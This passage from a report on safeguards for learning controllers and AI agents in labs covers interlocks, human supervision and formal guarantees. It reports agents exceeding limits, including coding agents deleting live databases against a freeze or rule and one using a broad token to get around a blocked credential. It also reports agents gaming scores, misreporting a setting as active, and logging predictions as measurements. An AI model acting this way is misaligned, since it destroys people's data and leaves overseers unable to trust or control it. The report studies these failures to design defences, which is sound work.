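0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

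or 1 run in 100,000. Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous choices also disable the interlock, perhaps because a shared sensor reads too low. The learner picks a bad setting because the reading looks fine, and the interlock does nothing for the same reason. The figure becomes

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 run in 2,000. The risk is about 50 times higher, although 95% of dangerous choices still meet a working interlock nearly every time.

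The next table shows what happens if engineers then try to improve matters. Each row covers 100,000 runs.

| Situation | Dangerous choices | Stopped by the interlock | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| 5% also disable the interlock | 1,000 | 949 | 51 |
| Same, with an interlock ten times as reliable | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Same, with every kind of dangerous choice ten times rarer | 100 | 95 | 5 |
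| Same, but the learner has eliminated only choices that leave the interlock working | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A better interlock barely helps, because its own failures were not the main problem. A better learner helps if it makes all dangerous choices rarer. In the last row, the learner also looks ten times safer and the interlock trips 19 times less often, yet almost as many runs end in harm. This could easily happen in practice, because people correct a learner after the trips they see, and a choice that disables the interlock produces no trip.

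The 5% is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher, engineers would need to see the interlock stop about 60 dangerous choices in a row. If the learner makes one dangerous choice per 100 runs, that takes about 6,000 runs, and a learner that makes a tenth as many would need about 60,000. Testing the connection directly is quicker. For example, engineers can feed a false reading into each shared sensor while the machine is in a harmless state and check whether anything else raises an alarm.

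At PSI, the learner and the interlock shared detectors, which helps the learner keep its distance from the interlock's limits. But if one detector read too low, both would miss the loss there unless another detector picked it up. A loss is less likely to go undetected with PSI's 224 signals than with a single sensor.

An optimizer may also be more likely than chance to find settings where a sensor fault is dangerous, because it searches for good readings and can end up exactly where the sensor's error makes them look better than they are. BCOOLER, for example, exploited the disagreement between two thermometers and had no way to tell which was wrong.

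Separate hardware doesn't guarantee independence either. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, petrol overflowed from a tank in December 2005. The tank had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch meant to stop the filling if the level rose too high. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), the gauge was stuck, as it had been repeatedly since August, and the switch didn't work. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* explains that the switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The supplier had not made this clear, so nobody fitted one. The explosions and fire engulfed 20 large tanks and caused about £1 billion in damage.

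The two devices had different parts and neither caused the other to fail, but both depended on people who had tolerated a faulty gauge and did not know how the switch worked. As a third check, the gauge system could raise an alarm if a tank's measured level did not match its expected movement. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that staff had apparently not set this up correctly for that tank.

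*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* describes Canadian rules that require a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and as isolated as possible from one another. Few of the learning experiments come close to meeting that standard, and it would be excessive for a laboratory drone.

### People as a safeguard

An operator can notice a hazard that nobody wrote down, which no other safeguard in the comparison can do. But people are also the least predictable layer. The draft annex that Frederickson reproduces puts the failure rate at 1% for a trained person who is not under stress, 10% for an operator responding to an alarm, and 50 to 100% for a person under stress. A learner that suddenly misbehaves on a fast machine is likely to put its supervisor under stress.

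Automation makes the supervisor's task harder. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. People do both poorly after long uneventful periods. Several studies cited in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* found that people cannot pay attention effectively for hours. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls the result the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and step in effectively.

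Less reliable automation would not solve this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Complacency affects experts as well as novices. The evidence on its causes is mixed, however. According to the full title of *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, mind wandering is independent of how reliable the automation is, so it may not be a sign of too much trust.

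This matters most in long deployments. During a 15-lap test in a car, a copilot can probably stay alert. The operators at Yokkaichi hesitated to stop the AI even in its first weeks, and after four years they are probably out of practice too. Bridges and his co-authors report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Regular drills, with the learner switched off for a shift, would reduce its savings but show whether the human layer still works.

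On fast machines, the backup has to be automatic. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor noticed the danger in time from another aircraft, but could only call for him to recover. As the instructor made his third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up.

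That system also shows why a safeguard must not interrupt too often. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To set the timing, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and recover at the last moment they found comfortable. They settled on having the system act less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash.

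### Downtime and hidden near misses

Interlocks interrupt production every time they trip. Bridges and his colleagues point out that an unnecessary shutdown can also be dangerous, because accidents can happen during the restart. Other safeguards can reduce performance, as the narrow operating range did at Google's data centres, although PSI's step limits made tuning faster.

A trusted interlock can also change how people work. The researchers who trained the reinforcement learner at PSI accepted dozens of interlock trips as feedback. That was reasonable with a weak beam going into a dump, but at full power they would have been relying on a single layer of protection each time.

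Safeguards can hide how close a machine came to harm, as PSI's interlock did by cutting off the last reading. Bridges and his co-authors say that a site should report between 20 and 100 near misses for every accident with losses, including each event that challenges the last one or two layers, but the industry's actual ratio is about 2. Few public accounts of learning systems report how often an outer layer intervened, which leaves a similar gap.

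A silent correction can also mislead the learner. If a building management system changes an action but the log keeps only the requested one, the model will link the result to a setting the plant never ran. Recording both the requested and applied actions fixes this, and the number of times they differ is a useful count of near misses.

### How much of the safety comes from the outer layers

The learner's own model caught almost none of the recorded failures, which is a reason to favour the outer layers. An interlock doesn't need a norm bound or a length-scale, and it works whether the learner is good or bad. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar case for Simplex, arguing that no amount of design and testing can guarantee that a learning system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

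But counting what caught the failures leaves out any failures that the learner avoided. The safe searches in PSI's low-current test and on the quadruped probably avoided violations that unconstrained searches would have caused. In the independent case of the worked example, making the learner ten times safer reduces harm exactly as much as making the interlock ten times more reliable, and the safer learner also prevents 900 shutdowns.

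A learner that rarely needs its interlock creates a problem of its own, because nobody finds out whether the interlock still works. If a device breaks without warning λ times a year and engineers test it every T years, its average chance of failing on demand is about

λT/2

because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one fault in 50 years and yearly tests, the chance is 1%. With a test every ten years, it is 10%. Frequent trips act as extra tests, although the trip that reveals a fault may also be the one that does the damage. As the learner improves, scheduled tests have to replace them.

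Both claims are therefore partly right, and the balance depends on the machine. At an accelerator or a chemical plant, the interlock or shutdown system limits the worst outcome, and the learner's caution mainly saves time and production. This holds only if the learner and the safeguard fail independently, so a sensor they share deserves more attention than widening the learner's confidence bounds (β) by another standard deviation. Hobbs and colleagues add that a run-time safeguard does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

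When a drone is close to the ground or a robot is in mid-jump, there may be no time for anything outside the learner to intervene. Safety then depends mostly on the safe set, which relies on the assumptions that engineers find hardest to check. For such machines, a soft floor or a cheap, sturdy test robot may add more protection than a better algorithm.

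## What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a database connection or a program that moves a magnet. Since 2025, several laboratories have let agents operate accelerators, X-ray instruments and fusion equipment. These deployments are the most similar to the tuners on drones and drives, and they share many of the same protections. But agents lack several things that made safe tuning possible.

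### What a tuner has and an agent lacks

A tuner changes a handful of numbers, and similar settings usually make the machine behave similarly. But similar commands from an AI agent can have very different effects. The command that deletes a test database may differ by a single identifier from the one that deletes the live database, so running the first without harm is no evidence that the second is safe.

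A tuner also starts from a controller that already works. The nearest equivalent for an agent is read-only access. An agent can't work outwards from there in small steps, as SafeOpt does, because the first command that changes something may be harmful.

Sensors measure overshoot and beam loss, but no sensor detects when an AI agent writes a misleading report or overwrites a customer record with a plausible wrong value. People may not discover such harm until weeks later, if at all.

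Finally, unlike a Gaussian process, which has no model of the engineer watching it, an agent reads its instructions and often the logs, and may behave differently when watched. The 3/n bound from a clean supervised record therefore applies only to the rate of harmful commands under supervision. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

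One advantage agents have over tuners is that they can use knowledge nobody has turned into a formula. In one of the X-ray experiments described below, an agent noticed that the scientist had entered a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, which SafeOpt would have accepted.

### Agents at light sources

The Advanced Light Source in California is a ring-shaped accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam usually means losing at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent there that turns a typed request into a plan, finds the right control channels among thousands, writes a program and runs it.

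The example task involved insertion devices, which are magnets whose gap determines what X-rays an experiment receives. A user asked the agent to look up each device's smallest and largest gap over the past three days, then move the gap between those values and back while measuring the beam size. Each sweep had 30 points, with a five-second wait and five readings per point, which comes to about six minutes per device. The agent completed the task, and the plots showed no significant difference in beam size between opening and closing the gap.

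Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, but the measurement still took about an hour. If writing the program by hand takes four hours, the whole job now takes a little over one hour instead of five.

The request limited the risk because every gap lay within a range the machine had used that week. The facility also required an operator to approve any program that writes to the control system. One approval apparently covers a whole program, here some 60 moves per device, so the operator has to judge code rather than individual moves. *Osprey* (2025) describes the software framework behind the agent, in which human oversight is optional, so each facility has to decide whether to switch it on.

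Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago treat an agent as a fallible operator in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. They reject written instructions as a safety boundary because a model may misapply them. Instead, they want the device's own software or the control system to enforce travel ranges, speed limits and forbidden combinations. They also recommend a gateway between the agent and the equipment that lets the agent read by default but write only to named channels. Changing the agent's code cannot lift that restriction.

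On the accelerator itself, agents mostly read data. One searched two years of records to find which beam position monitors failed most often, so that technicians could repair the worst ones. Another looked for the source of an unwanted 60 Hz motion of the beam and found a suspect power supply, which is awaiting inspection. The agents may write only to channels on an approved list, within a limit for each channel, and so far only in well-defined measurements. In one of these, the agent chooses the configuration for an existing magnet scan and starts it, but doesn't write the scan's logic.

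Du and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. On many of the experimental stations, a queue runs one operation at a time and rejects an agent's commands while a scan is in progress. It doesn't detect commands sent by another route, such as when an operator moves a motor by hand. The program that connects agents to this queue has no approval step, because its designers left that to the software that runs the agent. If that software has no approval step either, an agent can move the equipment without anyone reviewing the command. On the accelerator, nothing yet resolves conflicts between agents that try to use the same subsystem.

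*Lightfall* (2026) describes another control platform for X-ray stations that also keeps the agent and its tools outside the safety system. Device controllers and separate hardware protection reject unsafe commands, whether they come from a model, a person or another program.

### A setting that had no effect

Agents have also run experiments in which a Gaussian process chooses each measurement. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, totalling more than 50 active hours. One scientist gave instructions, and a team of agents moved the sample, analysed the data and configured the Gaussian process. The scientist requested 23 changes to the search, such as a new objective or a different region. The median time from a request to the first measurement under the new configuration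 was 22 minutes. Such changes used to take specialists a few hours each.

In the third session, the scientist wanted a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting existed in the configuration but had no effect, and another agent corrected the program. On this sample the mistake only reduced the resolution. If the setting had been a safety limit, the team would have been working without one while the agent reported that it was in place.

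Luthra and colleagues had a language model trace the corrections in the transcripts, then had people and other models check samples of its work. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant. The scientist caught an agent's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of the corrections in the three sessions, so most of the checking happened among the agents. We can't tell from the transcripts how many errors nobody caught.

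An agent can also raise its score without improving the result. In the optical experiments in *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent that received only a score raised it without any physical improvement in 23.6 to 39.0% of its decisions. With feedback based on measurable physical evidence, the share fell to between 0.9 and 1.9%. The same problem arose with BCOOLER's thermometers and the drives' stability proxies.

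### An agent that tunes ion sources

The AI agent most similar to a safe tuner is at the Chinese fusion company ENN. In *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tune ion sources, which supply the fast particles that heat a fusion plasma. Before each shot, the model proposes five settings: three voltages that produce and accelerate the ions, the gas flow, and a voltage that suppresses stray electrons.

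SafeOpt would struggle here because the same settings can give different results from one shot to the next. Three consecutive shots with identical settings gave currents of 41.5, 0 and 33.7 amperes. In 44% of 433 pairs of past shots with identical settings, experts had put the two results in different quality classes. The electrode surfaces and the state of the vacuum change from shot to shot, and nobody can measure them directly. The model therefore receives data from the last ten shots and similar past cases along with the latest readings.

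A separate program checks each proposal, and sends it to the machine only if:

- every setting is within the range the machine's controller permits
- no setting changes too much at once (the acceleration voltage, for example, may change by at most 5 kV per shot)
- the suppression voltage is between 4 and 10% of the acceleration voltage
- the combination lies outside regions where electrical breakdowns occurred before.

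When the program rejects a proposal, it returns the reason but never corrects the proposal itself. After three failures it calls the operator, who watches throughout but doesn't approve each shot. Hardware interlocks can still shut the machine down.

The agent chose the settings for 409 shots on five sources, and 355 of them (86.8%) produced a beam. On the four sources with comparable records, its rate was 86.1%, compared with 83.8% when operators chose the settings. Given the number of shots, the agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points below the operators' to 6 points above it. The two sets of shots also came from different periods and had different goals. The agent was probably about as good as the operators at getting a beam.

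The step limit mainly gives people time to react. In one experiment, the acceleration voltage ranged from about 21 to 44.5 kV, and under the limit a rise of that size takes at least five shots, or 15 to 25 minutes. The limit doesn't show where the usable range of settings ends. Of the three experiments with complete recordings, two ended with a shot that produced no usable beam and the third with a much shortened pulse, each time after the settings had risen.

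Shi and colleagues guarantee only that every command has passed the check, whatever the model proposes. They say this doesn't rule out a breakdown, a faulty sensor or a wrong configuration. The check is also slightly less independent of the agent than it looks, because the agent defines the forbidden regions by summarising the breakdown records. If it overlooks a region, the check will let through its proposals in that region. Shi and colleagues list logging rejected proposals and human interventions as a next step, so there is no count of near misses.

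### Agents that steer the optimizer

At ENN, the model replaces the optimizer, but other researchers keep Bayesian optimization and put an agent in charge of it. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Sara that can inspect the statistical model, use or overrule its suggestions, and change the search range, objectives and constraints during a run. With no background knowledge, Sara did about as well as a standard optimizer on artificial problems. It made faster early progress when given a plain-language description of the problem. None of the tests used a physical machine.

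Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues think AI agents could help tune controllers by using documentation and expert advice, but they list safety and reliability as open questions and call for thorough tests on real hardware.

Letting an agent change constraints is the obvious difficulty. In one demonstration, Sara turns a constrained problem into one with several objectives partway through. This is convenient when requirements change, but on a drive it could turn a vibration limit into something to trade against speed. An agent could reasonably be allowed to tighten limits but not loosen them, with the original limits stored where it can't change them.

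Brunzema and colleagues also report a rarer fault from early experiments, in which the agent recorded the model's predictions as measurements. The first section's worked example shows how this would affect a safe search. With β = 2, one trial certified settings up to 0.385 length-scales away, but not the setting at half a length-scale, where the model predicted −0.71. If the agent then recorded −0.71 as a noise-free measurement, the prediction would stay the same, but the uncertainty there would drop to zero and the safe set would reach about 0.95 length-scales without a second trial. This is worse than the Opel's false readings, because an alarm that compares measurements with predictions can't detect an invented value that matches the prediction exactly.

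An explicit prohibition in the agent's instructions was enough to prevent this fault. Sara was also instructed to think again after every trial, but still sometimes ran trials in batches. Brunzema and colleagues conclude that fully enforcing such instructions would need limits in the software around the model. For measurements, the simplest limit is to let only the machine's own data system write to the log.

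An agent may only need to begin the search. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) compares ways of dividing the work on a set of benchmark problems. An agent that ran the whole search scored 0.569. The score was 0.570 when the agent began the search and then handed it to TuRBO, a conventional optimizer that searches a small region around the best result so far. If that holds on real machines, an agent could set up the problem, a person could check the ranges and constraints, and a program with fixed rules could run the trials. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a system with some of this separation, which keeps the agent's reasoning apart from the programs that run the experiments.

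An agent can also write a procedure instead of operating the machine itself. In *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (2026), agents wrote programs for getting a beam to circulate in a new ring and improved them over repeated benchmark experiments. Engineers can test a finished program before it runs on the accelerator, which they can't do with a decision an agent makes during operation.

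### Two deleted databases

The best-known failures of agents happened in software companies. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes at the time.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch in a test environment, then used an access token with broad permissions to send the cloud provider a single command that deleted the database and the backups stored with it. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database,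 Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Would the protections around machine tuners have helped?

| Protection | PocketOS | Replit |
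|---|---|---|
| Limits outside the model | Yes, if the token had worked only on test systems | Yes, if the freeze had removed write access |
| Small, reversible steps | Yes, if deletions took effect after a delay | Yes, in the same way |
| Automatic fallback | Only with a backup the agent couldn't reach | Only with a backup the agent couldn't reach |
| Manual reactivation | Yes, if the credential error had suspended the agent | Yes, if only a person could have lifted the freeze |
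| Longer list of constraints | No, the instructions already covered it | No, the freeze already covered it |

Limits outside the model would have been the most reliable protection, and they carry over almost unchanged from interlocks. Both companies had a rule against what happened, but the rule was text that the model could fail to follow. At PocketOS, the credential mismatch accidentally blocked the agent, as an interlock would, until the agent used the other token. An engineer who adds a limit therefore has to look for every other route to the same equipment. Du and colleagues, for example, forbid agents to open their own connections to the control system.

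For AI agents, a limit on step size has to apply to a command's effects, such as the number of records it deletes, because there is no useful way to measure the distance between commands. With a cap of 100 records per minute, deleting the roughly 2,400 records in the Replit case would have taken about 24 minutes, long enough for someone to notice. Making actions reversible is probably worth more than limiting their size. If a deleted database stays recoverable for a week, its size hardly matters. An agent can't take back actions such as sending an email or a payment, so those need approval beforehand.

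Automatic fallback carries over less well. A backup controller can catch a pendulum because the pendulum takes a moment to fall, but the PocketOS command did all its damage at once. The only option left was recovery, and the command had also removed the nearest means of recovery. In Simplex terms, the complex part was able to destroy the simple part. Falling back can also leave a job half done. Du and colleagues warn that a command may have taken effect even if it gets no response, so software that simply retries it, or tries to undo its presumed effects, can make matters worse.

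Manual reactivation looks more useful for agents than it did for cooling plants. If the agent at PocketOS had lost its tools when a system refused it access, and a person had been required to restore them, someone would have looked at the mismatch before anything happened. But coding agents often run into errors, and a person who has to restart one every ten minutes will soon do it without checking why it stopped. Agents should therefore be suspended for refused access, not for ordinary errors. Approval steps have the same weakness, and they work only if the request shows what the command will affect.

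A longer list of prohibitions would not have helped either company. Trane's building managers had trouble describing the bad states of even one cooling plant, and nobody can list every harmful command that a general-purpose agent might send. Facilities such as the Advanced Photon Source avoid this problem by listing what is allowed. With a list like that, an omission would delay an agent's work rather than let it delete a database. But the list would also make the agent less useful, since much of its value lies in doing things that nobody planned for.

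These verdicts rely on hindsight and on two cases that became news because they went badly, so they can't show how often the same protections would have blocked harmless work. Both cases also involved obvious damage that people discovered quickly. None of the five protections would do much about an agent that slowly fills a database with plausible errors using only permitted commands.

### Could an agent carry a guarantee?

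David Dalrymple and colleagues want more than layers of protection. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that it causes a specified harm. The guarantee requires a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification according to the model.

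SafeOpt is roughly a small version of this. Its world model is the Gaussian process with its norm bound, its specification is the list of constraints, and its verifier is the test a setting must pass to enter the safe set. In the documented cases, failures came from the world model, as with the altered Crazyflie, or from the specification, as with the AR.Drone's missing limit on rotation, and not from an error in the theorem.

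Critics of formal verification for AI expect the same weakness on a far larger scale. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, and that nobody can model and measure the physical world in enough detail for a proof to rule out the most serious threats. The ion sources support this view. They have five settings and years of records, yet Shi and colleagues know of no validated simulator that predicts how one will respond from shot to shot. An agent with access to email and a command line acts on people and other software, which are much harder to model than an ion source.

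The proposal partly addresses this. Its world model needs to cover only the effects that matter for the specification, and it is allowed to overestimate the danger, so it doesn't have to predict exactly. The Lipschitz rule on the Opel worked this way. But a very cautious model may permit almost nothing, as when SafeOpt's original formula required 211 standard deviations.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme concentrated on bounded applications such as energy networks, where engineers already have good models, and that seems the right place to start.

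For general-purpose agents, it is feasible to guarantee which commands an agent can run, but not what effects those commands will have. If an agent's only access token works only on a test system, the "world model" is essentially a table of permissions, and we can show that the agent can't delete the live database by checking that table and the software that enforces it. ENN's check on its ion sources is of this kind. Such a guarantee would have prevented PocketOS's 30-hour outage, but it doesn't cover the harm an agent can do with the commands it is allowed to use. Proving that those commands are safe would require the world model that the critics doubt anyone can build.
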